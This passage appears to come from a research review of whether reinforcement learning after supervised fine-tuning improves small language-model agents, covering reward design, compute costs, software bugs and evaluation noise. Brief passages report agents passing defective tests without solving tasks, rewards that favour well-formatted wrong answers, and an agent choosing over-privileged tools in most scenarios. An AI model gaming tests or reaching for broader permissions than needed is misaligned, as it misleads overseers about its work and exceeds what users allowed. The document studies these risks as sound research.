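Training also used partial credit, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed plus an extra 0.2 for passing all of them. On a task with eight tests, an attempt earns 0.125 for passing one, 0.5 for passing four, and 1.2 for passing all eight. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%.

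Finally, Shen and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode. With it on, the model often exceeded the length limit within the first few turns, which made many training attempts unusable. Raoof and colleagues' published RL settings left reasoning on, which may also help explain the different outcomes. Shen and colleagues' main results don't separate the effects of the easier tasks, the partial credit and the shorter replies.

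Yao and colleagues also gave partial credit, but it made their narrowly trained agent worse. Their bonus for complete success was larger than Shen and colleagues', so a weak incentive to finish doesn't explain the difference. Test quality is a more likely reason. Yao and colleagues judged only 10% of the tasks in their failed experiment to be free of defects, and about half had tests that an agent could pass without solving the problem. Shen and colleagues checked that no test passed before the agent acted and that a reference solution passed them all. They also discarded tasks whose tests enforced unstated requirements.

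Tmax provides two further cases of RL working without agent demonstrations. In Yao and colleagues' tests, Tmax's RL-only version of Qwen3-8B averaged 14.6 on the four terminal benchmarks, versus 11.2 for the SFT-only version in the same harness. RL also improved the newer Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. RIVER used less than 30% of the Tmax tasks and increased the gain from RL by an average of 106% on TBLite and 30% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The exact percentages are uncertain because those averages include a 27-billion-parameter model and the Tmax figures come from its own developers' tests.

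Neither Qwen3.5 recipe included an SFT stage, so the results don't show what RL adds after SFT. They do fit Yao and colleagues' view that stronger starting models can do without demonstrations. This may be partly because developers now include agent tasks in a model's general training, which would give a newly released model something like the missing SFT stage.

A model that starts without demonstrations faces a different risk when its reward has several parts, because a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained Qwen3-4B to divide questions among larger models and tools. Their RL reward has four parts, each worth up to one point: a correct answer, correct formatting, varied use of tools, and low cost. An attempt with a wrong answer can therefore score 3 by doing well on the other three parts, while an attempt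 with a correct answer can score only 2 if it uses one tool at a time and goes far over budget.

If both attempts appeared in the same group, GRPO would favour the wrong one. A model that seldom answers correctly could get better at producing well-formatted wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues first ran SFT on 4,470 trajectories that all ended in correct answers. This should make correct attempts more common when RL begins, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the reward.

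### What published pipelines can and cannot show

RL can improve a small terminal agent that has already had SFT. Raoof and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all compared scores before and after RL and found gains on benchmarks they had not trained on. They used different RL methods and demonstrations, so the gains are unlikely to come from a quirk in one team's code.

Published agents are a poor guide to how often an RL stage helps, because a team that adds RL and sees no improvement can release the SFT agent and never mention the attempt. Published two-stage agents will therefore include too many successes, and nobody knows how many failures are missing. SFT-only results, such as Nemotron-Terminal-8B's, don't fill this gap because they can't show whether RL would have helped.

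Raoof and colleagues' eight task sources suggest how large this bias could be. If eight teams had each tried one source and only the most successful had published, readers would see a gain of 6.6 points, although the median team had gained about 0.3. Choosing the best source is sensible, and Raoof and colleagues report all eight, but most papers describe only the final recipe. A developer who copies the general idea with different tasks should expect a smaller gain.

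Success rates can also miss changes that matter to users. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools that could each complete the task, three of which had broader powers than it required. Some calls to the narrower tools failed temporarily. Qwen3-8B used one of the broader tools in 64.9% of 544 scenarios. A reward for completing the task is the same whichever kind of tool the agent uses, so an RL stage could raise an agent's success rate while making it use the broader tools more often.

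Published pipelines also rarely include a continued-SFT control. The closest substitute among these terminal agents is another 8-billion-parameter model from Raoof and colleagues, trained with SFT alone on 100,000 trajectories. It averaged 27.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for the agent trained on about 10,000 demonstrations followed by RL. The SFT-only agent did better on SWE-bench Verified (38.9 vs. 31.9) and worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (10.9 vs. 13.5). It was trained on a different mixture of tasks and did not continue from the checkpoint used for RL, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the RL stage. However, it suggests that a developer with access to a good teacher could get a similar average improvement from more demonstrations.

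## Unequal budgets and weak baselines

Whether more demonstrations are a better buy than an RL stage depends on what each one costs. Most comparisons of SFT and RL raise the same question, because the two methods use different resources and it is hard to give every arm an equal share of each. These are the usual inequalities and the direction in which they bias the result:

| Resource | How it becomes unequal | Bias |
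|---|---|---|
| Examples | RL tries each task eight times, while SFT sees one demonstration of it | Towards RL |
| Examples | The two-stage arm splits a fixed dataset between SFT and RL, as in the Dialpad study | Against adding RL |
| Compute | The RL stage comes on top of a finished SFT stage | Towards adding RL |
| Teacher generation | The budget leaves out the cost of producing demonstrations | Towards SFT |
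| Tuning | Researchers search harder for good settings for the method they propose | Towards the proposed method |
| Reward | The program that scores the test also supplies the RL reward | Towards RL |

The reward is the hardest of these to judge. Training directly on what the test measures is a real advantage if users want the same thing. Otherwise, RL can raise the score without making the agent more useful, as happened with Llama on the chemistry questions.

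### What each method costs

The usual estimate of compute counts arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A forward pass, in which the model reads or writes a token, takes about two. A backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about four. SFT does both, so training a model with *N* parameters on a demonstration of *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations.

In GRPO, the model first generates an attempt, at a cost of 2*ND*, and then trains on it, at a cost of 6*ND*. For eight attempts at one task, the total is

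8 × (2 + 6) × *ND* = 64*ND*

If the attempts are as long as the demonstration, GRPO needs 64/6, or 10.7, times as much compute per task as supervised fine-tuning. Versions with a KL penalty also run a frozen reference model over every attempt, which raises the total from 64*ND* to 80*ND*. These totals exclude the time an agent spends waiting for web pages or containers. *BREAD* (2025) uses a different accounting convention and puts GRPO with eight attempts at 48*ND*, without counting generation separately.

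*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) applies the 6*ND* and 64*ND* formulas to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Three passes through 46,000 demonstrations, averaging 4,200 tokens each, took 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Fifty RL steps with 128 problems each took 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, half as many as SFT. By the same formula, the full run of 500 steps used four to five times as much compute as SFT. To match that run's compute, a continued-SFT control would need 13 to 15 more passes through the demonstrations.

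Counting the teacher's compute, as Vattikonda and colleagues did, can almost close the compute gap between SFT and GRPO. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters writes demonstrations for a student with 8 billion, and the student trains on each one once. Generating each token takes 2 × 70 = 140 billion operations and training on it takes 6 × 8 = 48 billion, for a total of 188 billion. GRPO takes 64 × 8 = 512 billion. Their teacher's success rate on WorkArena's held-out goals was 36%. If the developer discards failed attempts at that rate, generating each usable token takes 140 / 0.36 = 389 billion operations. The total for SFT rises to 437 billion, and GRPO uses only 1.2 times as much.

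Two RL runs with the same total compute can also get different amounts of training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the GRPO budget into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. In its experiments training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their compute for updates when a simple program scored the attempts. That share was about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter model scored them, partly because the scoring itself used some of the budget. Scoring could also reduce the share left for updates when a small agent's attempts need a language model as judge, since the judge is often larger than the agent.

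### Equal data, equal compute and equal cost

Researchers can match the arms in three ways, and each answers a different question.

An equal-data comparison gives every arm the same tasks and shows which method learns more from a limited supply. It tends to favour RL, which can try each task many times.

An equal-compute comparison gives every arm the same number of operations, so it shows which method uses compute more effectively. The result depends on whether the SFT arm's extra compute goes to training on new demonstrations or repeating old ones.

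An equal-cost comparison gives every arm the same budget, which includes spending on the teacher's fees, the machines that run the environment and the engineers' time. Developers need this comparison, but its result changes with prices and with what they already own.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using either RL or SFT, and tested the resulting models on 12 benchmarks of more general reasoning. The base model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8. The SFT models learned from solutions written by either the finished RL model or the larger Qwen3-14B.

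| SFT data matched to RL by | Number of solutions | Score with the RL model's solutions | Score with Qwen3-14B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems, one correct solution each | About 15,000 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Total attempts, right or wrong | About 138,000 | 43.7 | 36.7 |

RL scored 5.1 points higher than SFT when SFT trained on one of the RL model's solutions per problem. The lead was only 0.1 points when SFT trained on as many solutions as RL had attempts. When Qwen3-14B's solutions replaced a tenth of that larger set, SFT scored 44.4, slightly ahead of RL.

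However, SFT loses this comparison on an equal budget, because the RL run had to happen before its model could write the solutions. When the solutions came from Qwen3-14B, which needed no such run, RL stayed 7.1 points ahead even with the number of attempts matched. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, which is useful to a developer who wants to train several models, but not that SFT could have replaced RL.

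Part of RL's lead may also come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. Two versions of MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options per question, account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point lead. After training on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored about 1% on both, far below chance, so it was probably not giving its answers in the expected format.

Hou and colleagues also used fewer different solutions while keeping SFT compute roughly constant, so the model saw each solution more often, and general reasoning got worse. A continued-SFT control that only repeats old demonstrations is therefore likely to be weaker than one with new demonstrations, and a weaker control makes RL look better. If a teacher is available, the control should use new demonstrations from it.

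The result may also depend on the compute budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models to play chess and looked for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew, but in Patel and colleagues' mathematical model it eventually fell again. In an equal-compute comparison, RL could therefore score worse at one budget and better at another, so a fair experiment should report scores at several budgets.

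Developers sometimes decide during training that more SFT is a better use of their budget than more RL. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports that a second RL run on its model of about a billion parameters brought limited improvement and eventually became unstable. The developers returned to SFT because they judged it more efficient at that point, but they did not test this by running both options from the same checkpoint.

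### Faulty supervised baselines

Equal budgets don't make a comparison fair if one arm's training code is broken. Several papers had reported that mixed-policy methods, which combine demonstrations and RL in one stage, beat SFT followed by RL on mathematics. While checking these claims, Limozin and colleagues found two bugs in widely used SFT software.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many processors. To save memory, trainers split each batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up the gradients, which indicate how the parameters should change. In one memory-saving mode, only the gradients from the first piece reached the optimiser, which updates the parameters. With a batch of 64 examples in eight pieces, the model would have learned from only eight examples. The bug dated from September 2024 and could affect any software that used this mode,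 including the popular packages TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF and some other packages averaged the loss. They averaged within each piece and then averaged the results, so a token in a short piece counted more than a token in a long one. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but this method gives 1.5.

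Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, then retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds each time. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general test.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimiser repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate package without the optimiser bug | 53.8 |

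The bugs lowered the baseline score by 5.7 points. On the same six tests, RL after correct SFT added about five points, so the software error was as large as the effect that many of these experiments are meant to measure. The mixed-policy methods did not use the faulty optimiser code, so only the baselines they were compared with were too low.

Poor training settings also weakened a baseline, even without a bug. SRFT, one of the methods, was compared with an SFT baseline that used a tenth of the usual learning rate and twice the usual batch size. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline and got a score of 48.3, while SFT with better settings scored 53.8. Against the stronger baseline, SRFT's lead fell from 7.6 points to 2.1.

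With sound SFT, the two-stage pipeline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, beating all five published methods, the best of which had a reported average of 53.2. SFT alone scored 52.2, so RL added 4.8 points. A separate run of 50 RL steps, with a learning rate five times higher, reached 55.6, which is about 70% of the gain in a tenth of the steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, 500 steps of RL raised the average on five mathematics tests from 33.9 to 43.7.

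These results support adding RL after SFT, but only for mathematics problems with single written answers. The experiment had no RL-only arm and no continued-SFT control, so it can't show whether the gains from SFT and RL add together or whether more SFT would have done as well. Some of the improvement may come from shorter answers. RL cut the average reply in training from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, and the tests capped replies at 8,192 tokens, so fewer replies may have been cut off.

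A broken SFT stage could raise or lower the gain from later RL, because it leaves more errors for RL to correct but gives it a worse starting point. In this experiment, RL from the faulty checkpoint finished with a lower training reward. Nobody has checked how many agent experiments used the affected software.

RL code can have hidden faults too. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examined how six open-source packages pass new parameters from the optimiser to the program that generates attempts. The optimiser stores each parameter at high precision, but the generating program uses a copy rounded to the bf16 format. A parameter of about 0.016 has to change by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. At a common learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, that takes about 60 updates in the same direction. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1%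 of the copied values changed at each step, so the attempts came from a model that was 50 to 150 steps out of date.

They fix this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, and computing the training loss on the same rounded copy. Across 25 matched pairs of runs on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this raised the score by an average of 6.1 points. Scores were more than a point higher in 18 pairs and lower in only one. The tasks were puzzles, games, mathematics and code, not multi-step agent work. Still, the usual rounding could be hiding gains from RL wherever the learning rate is low. Of the runs where Gan and colleagues found no gain, those with the lowest learning rates may be affected if their software rounds the same way.

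RL can also look useless when a run is too short. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that RL sometimes brought no improvement, and attributes this to runs kept short to save money. Extending one run to 280 steps raised the scores. The 50-step result from mathematics therefore doesn't show how many steps another model will need.

### What the starting model has already learned

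The four-arm comparison treats the instruct model as untrained, but its developer may already have trained it with RL or on agent data. The flagship Qwen3 models went through four training stages after pretraining. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the last stage included RL on tool use, with complete multi-turn attempts and feedback from real environments. The small models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, skipped these stages and learned from the larger ones. They first trained on the larger models' outputs, then generated their own replies and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. This took a tenth of the GPU hours that the four-stage training would have needed.

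Qwen3-8B, the model in most of the terminal experiments, may therefore have inherited some of the effects of agent RL before anyone outside Qwen trained it. The small Qwen3-VL models, one of which Gan and colleagues used for their web agent, may have too, since the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of training from stronger teachers. For the newer Qwen3.5 4B, Qwen advertises reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments". RL on such a model adds to the RL it has already had, as it did for the model behind Koa, and the "RL only" label is misleading.

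This hidden training can distort the comparison in either direction. The instruct model may already have some of the gains RL would otherwise have made, which makes the gain after SFT look larger by comparison. The training may also give the model enough skill to earn its first rewards, so RL alone works and demonstrations seem unnecessary. We can't tell from published scores which effect is larger.

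A base model may already have seen instruction data, because developers increasingly mix it into earlier training. *OctoThinker* (2025) found that this changes how well RL works later. In one mixture, instructions made up only 1% of the data, and the model that had seen them did better after 200 steps of RL than the one that had not. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gets closer to a clean start by applying SFT and RL to checkpoints from partway through pretraining. This is practical for mathematics, but such early checkpoints may be too weak to complete any agent task.

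The starting model may also have been trained on test problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* deliberately included test problems in a small model's SFT data. Before RL, a detector given one problem from that data and one the model had not been trained on could tell which was which 91% of the time. After 280 steps of RL, the detector did little better than guessing, while the model's scores had gone up. Part of a gain from RL after SFT on contaminated data could therefore come from memorized answers, and the usual checks might miss the contamination.

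*Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models on several kinds of task and found that a model's existing strength at a task was a better explanation than contamination for differences in how it responded to RL. Some models were strong on tasks with no sign of contamination. Either way, a result from one starting model may not hold for another, even at the same size.

### A fair experiment

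A fair test of whether RL adds gains after SFT needs six arms, all starting from the same released model:

| Arm | Training | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None |
| SFT only | Demonstrations, until the validation score stops rising | Set by the validation score |
| RL only | RL on the instruct model | Same as the RL stage after SFT |
| SFT then RL | RL from the SFT checkpoint | Fixed in advance |
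| Continued SFT | More SFT from the same checkpoint, on new demonstrations if possible | Same compute as the RL stage |
| Rejection fine-tuning | SFT on the agent's own successes, from the same checkpoint | Same tasks and number of attempts as the RL stage |

Rejection fine-tuning is included because it uses the same reward as RL. If RL still scores higher, access to the reward can't be the reason.

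For the same number of attempts, rejection fine-tuning uses less compute than GRPO because it trains only on successes. With eight attempts per task and a 40% success rate, it uses 8 × 2 = 16 units of *ND* to generate the attempts and 3.2 × 6 = 19.2 to train on the successes. The total of 35.2 is 55% of GRPO's 64. A second version of rejection fine-tuning should use the remaining compute on more tasks, so that readers can also compare the two methods at equal compute.

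Each trained arm should get the same number of trial runs to find good settings, including the learning rate, using validation tasks that are not in the final test. RL needs one search for models that have had SFT and another for models that have not, because Vattikonda and colleagues found that the best settings differ. Researchers should check that the SFT loss and gradients match those from a second software package, as Limozin and colleagues did to confirm their repairs. For RL, they should check that the copy of the model generating the attempts keeps receiving the optimiser's updated weights.

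The results should include scores at several points in training and the total resources used to reach them. Wilhelm and Kao recommend separate figures for generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. Reports on agent experiments should also include the teacher's compute or fees (counting failed demonstrations), the hours the environments ran, and the resources used in trial runs. Readers can then leave out whatever they already own and compare methods on equal budgets.

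Few teams can afford all of this. A developer who only wants to know whether to add RL to an existing agent can skip the RL-only arm, which is needed only to test whether the gains from SFT and RL add together. The continued-SFT arm is worth keeping because more SFT is the main alternative use of the money.

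## Evaluation noise and how large a gain must be to show

Chance affects an agent's score even when budgets are equal and the code is correct. This randomness has several sources, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of noise | What could have turned out differently | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The test could have contained other tasks of the same kind | More tasks |
| Sampling and environment | The same agent could get a different result on a second attempt | More attempts per task |
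| Training seed | The same recipe could produce a better or worse agent | More training runs |
| Choice of checkpoint | The best-looking checkpoint may just have been lucky | Choose it on separate validation tasks |
| Choice of run | The best-looking run may just have been lucky | Report every run, or retest the best one |

Tasks, sampling and training seeds can move a score either way. Choosing the best checkpoint or run moves it up.

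### A three-point gain on 200 questions

In the chemistry experiment by Dariani and colleagues, RL raised the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B agent's pass rate from 65.5% to 68.5% on 200 questions, or from 131 correct answers to 137. If an agent answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error estimates how much a score would vary between equally good sets of questions. It is 3.4 points before RL and 3.3 after. If the two agents had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.4<sup>2</sup> + 3.3<sup>2</sup>), or about 4.7 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from −6.2 to +12.2 points.

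Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an experiment needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> *V* / δ<sup>2</sup>

Here δ is the gain to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ. For the chemistry scores, *V* is 0.226 + 0.216 = 0.442, so detecting a three-point gain takes about 3,900 questions per agent.

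With 200 questions, the power is only about 10%. The observed gain would have to reach 9.2 points, three times the true gain, to count as significant, so significant results from small tests tend to overestimate the true gain.

### Comparing agents question by question

The chemistry agents answered the same questions, which allows a paired comparison. Questions that both agents get right or both get wrong add almost no noise, so the standard error depends mainly on how often only one agent is right. In each row below, the score would rise from 131 to 137.

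| Questions RL fixed | Questions RL broke | Standard error of the gain (points) | Exact McNemar *p* | Questions needed to detect three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 250 |
| 13 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.26 | 860 |
| 23 | 17 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 1,700 |

The same two totals could therefore be fairly good evidence of a gain or hardly any, and readers can tell which only if the paper publishes the result for each question.

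When it doesn't, readers can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025): across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference was usually about the same as the standard error of one score. In the chemistry example, this lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.7 points to 3.3 and the number of questions needed from 3,900 to about 1,900. An agent before and after RL may be more alike than a typical pair, in which case pairing would help more.

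Repeated attempts reduce the noise further. If each agent attempts every question *K* times, the variance of the gain is

(ω<sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K* + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K*) / *n*

where ω<sup>2</sup> is the variation in the true gain from question to question, and σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup> are the sampling variances of the two agents. More attempts shrink only the sampling terms. In an example Miller works out for 198 questions, ten attempts instead of one lower the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5.

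Wang compares two training runs of a software agent, both started from the same checkpoint, which is close to comparing SFT with RL. On 500 tasks, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

These formulas treat questions as independent, so they don't suit tests with several versions of the same web page, like the test used for the null result. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

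### Why saturation is harder to prove than a gain

To show saturation or stacking, an experiment has to estimate the interaction between SFT and RL, which takes four scores. If the scores have independent errors and each has a standard error of *s*, their variances add. A gain, which is the difference between two scores, then has a standard error of √2*s*, or about 1.4*s*, and the interaction has one of 2*s*.

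In the chemistry example, RL added 6.0 points to the instruct model and 3.0 after SFT. The interaction is −3.0 points with an unpaired standard error of 6.8, so its 95% interval runs from −16.4 to +10.4. That range includes both complete saturation and strong stacking. Detecting a three-point interaction would take about 8,100 questions per arm.

The interaction is also often smaller than the gains. Suppose RL adds 12 points before SFT and six after it. The interaction is then six points, half the first gain, which quadruples the number of questions needed. Its variance is also twice as large, which doubles the number again. Detecting the interaction would therefore take eight times as many questions as detecting the 12-point gain.

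Pairing also reduces the standard error here. For each question, a researcher can add the results of the two-stage agent and the untrained model, subtract those of the SFT-only and RL-only agents, and calculate the standard error from these values. If all the agents are as closely correlated as Wang's rule implies, the standard error falls from 2*s* to 1.4*s*.

### How much agents vary on the same tasks

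Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same test in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used three models with 32 to 123 billion parameters, two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8. At the middle value of 1.5, detecting a two-point gain on these tasks takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

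Greedy decoding (temperature 0) did not remove the variation. Rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change a word, and an agent's later actions build on that change. In two attempts at one bug, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens. In one attempt it continued with "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other it continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

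Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If an agent's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions, greedy decoding turns each chance into certain success or failure. The total variance for one attempt stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, and repeated attempts can't reduce it.

The settings can affect scores much more than the noise does. One of the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview, is a version of Qwen3-32B that its developers trained with RL on software tasks. The table gives the average success rates of both models in percent.

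| Harness and temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent, recommended temperature | 16.4 | 31.4 | +15.0 |
| nano-agent, temperature 0 | 16.4 | 20.4 | +4.0 |
| R2E-Gym, recommended temperature | 23.9 | 34.4 | +10.5 |
| R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 22.3 | 19.2 | −3.1 |

Run-to-run variation gives each difference a standard error below 0.8 points, so it can't explain an 18-point range. The same RL training looks like a large success or a failure depending on the decoding settings. These models are well above the small size range, but the result is a good reason to test small agents with the decoding settings their users will have.

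### Seeds and settings in small reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine mathematics models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 sampling seeds for each. One of the tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure is probably a range between runs, since the standard deviation can't exceed about nine points on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers. In their later retest of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and its RL versions, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 was between 3.3 and 7.7 points.

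Other choices had effects of similar size. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the cutoff for unlikely words moved them by up to 8. Running the same 1.5B model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use the same machines and software for both agents.

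The retest is also evidence about RL after SFT, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had already been fine-tuned on a larger model's written reasoning. Of nine RL models that started from it, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the benchmarks. Its average over ten seeds was 37.0% on AIME 2024, up from the starting model's 28.7%, and 30.3% on AIME 2025, up from 22.3%. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement when they retested those models.

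### How much training runs vary

Testing one trained agent many times doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Several 2026 papers measured this variation by repeating RL with new seeds. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a 4B model to locate elements on a screen, which is a single step of an agent's work. *DAGent* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to do research, and *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a much larger agent to develop machine-learning models. The table also includes repeated runs from experiments in earlier sections.

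| Source | Model size | RL runs | Variation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WinDOM* | 4B | 3 | Range 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Gan and colleagues | 4B | 6 | Standard deviation 2.5 |
| Hu and colleagues | 7B | 3 from each of two SFT sets | Standard deviations 0.2 and 1.1 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8B | 3, with slightly different settings | Range 1.6 to 2.0 |
| *DAGent* | 8B | 3 per method | Standard deviation below 1.6 |
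| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 3 | Standard deviation 1.0 |

Most of these figures are small compared with a gain of five or ten points, but they are rough. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the estimate. Scores also vary more on individual benchmarks than on an average of several. For one of Hu and colleagues' SFT sets, the standard deviation was 1.1 points overall and 3.4 on questions about scientific charts.

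Detecting a gain of δ takes about 2(2.8σ/δ)<sup>2</sup> training runs per arm, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. A three-point gain takes two runs per arm when σ is 1 and 11 when it is 2.5. In *What Broke & Why*, σ was about 5, so the same gain would take 44 runs per arm, and a two-point gain about 99. Few developers could do that many runs. Many don't repeat their runs, and the main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trained agents with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, come from one seed each.

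Smaller models may need more runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used RL to train coding models and reported a standard deviation over three seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and below 0.5 at 32 billion.

Changing only the seed can understate how much results vary between training runs. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35B agent to correct specific mistakes in using a computer, varying both the seed and the sample of training data. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the choice of data and from differences between runs with identical settings. In five runs meant to teach the agent to click a particular filter, it clicked the filter on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test screens. Sahu and Pandey estimate that with this much variation, a single-run improvement of the size papers usually report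 would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. Their measure is one action on selected screens, which probably varies more than success over a whole benchmark.

SFT results also vary with the random seed. *WinDOM* and *MLToolBench* started every RL run from the same SFT checkpoint, so their figures do not include this variation. An experiment could include it by training several SFT checkpoints with different seeds, running RL from each, and averaging the gains. Each gain would be measured from the agent's own SFT checkpoint, so a lucky SFT run would not count as an RL success.

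### Choosing the best run

Suppose 18 training runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. If the errors are independent, the best score will exceed the average by about 1.8 standard errors. The excess is 0.8 for three runs, 1.4 for eight and 2.5 for 100. On a 200-question test with scores near 67%, the best of 18 would be about six points above the average, twice the gain in the chemistry example.

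Runs tested on the same tasks aren't fully independent, because an easy set of tasks raises all their scores together. Only the remaining variation affects how far the best run scores above the average. In Gan and colleagues' null result, the standard deviation across six seeds was 2.5 points, so the best of 18 equally good runs would score about 4.5 points above the average by chance. Their best run beat the SFT agent by 3.6 points, which is less than that.

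The same calculation can support a gain. The best of Raoof and colleagues' eight task sources added 6.6 points. Their repeated runs suggest a standard deviation of about one point, so luck would account for roughly 1.4 points of that gain.

Picking the best of many checkpoints has a similar but smaller effect, because neighbouring checkpoints behave alike. The bias is worst when researchers pick the best of many runs or checkpoints for RL but have only one for SFT.

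### When "no significant difference" means no gain

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest, the model Open-RS2 scored 2.6 points higher on AIME 2024 than its starting model. Sampling noise alone gives this difference a 95% interval from −3 to +8 points, so this result doesn't rule out a large gain. MATH500, which has 500 problems, gives a better reason to doubt a gain, since Open-RS2 scored 84.1% and its starting model scored 84.9%.

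An equivalence test, like the one in the null result, can provide positive evidence that a gain is negligible, but it needs a large sample. In the unpaired chemistry comparison, the 90% interval extends 7.7 points on either side of the estimate, so the test would fail with a five-point margin even if the two scores were identical. If there were truly no difference, the test would need about 1,500 questions per agent to have an 80% chance of passing, or about 760 with the pairing that Wang's rule assumes.

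*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for flattery in language models, clearly distinguishes between failing to detect an effect and showing that it is close to zero. It calls one small effect in a 4B model "unresolved, not confirmed null" because the test could only have ruled out effects above 15.2 points. In another test of a 4B model, with 196 items, it confirmed that the effect was within 4.5 points of zero.

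The equivalence margin should depend on how small a gain would still be useful. Gan and colleagues used five points, and the 90% interval for one of their "equivalent" agents ran from 0 to +4.1. A developer who would value a three-point gain can't dismiss RL on that evidence. To demonstrate saturation, an experiment has to show both that RL helps the instruct model and that its gain after SFT is within a small margin of zero.

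### The smallest gains that common tests can detect

The table gives the smallest effects, in percentage points, that a test can detect with 80% power when each agent attempts every task once. It assumes independent tasks and average scores near 50% unless it states otherwise. The paired columns use Wang's rule.

| Test | Tasks | Gain, unpaired | Gain, paired | Interaction, unpaired | Interaction, paired |
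|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 51.1 | 36.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 29.7 | 21.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores near 10% | 89 | 12.6 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 12.6 |
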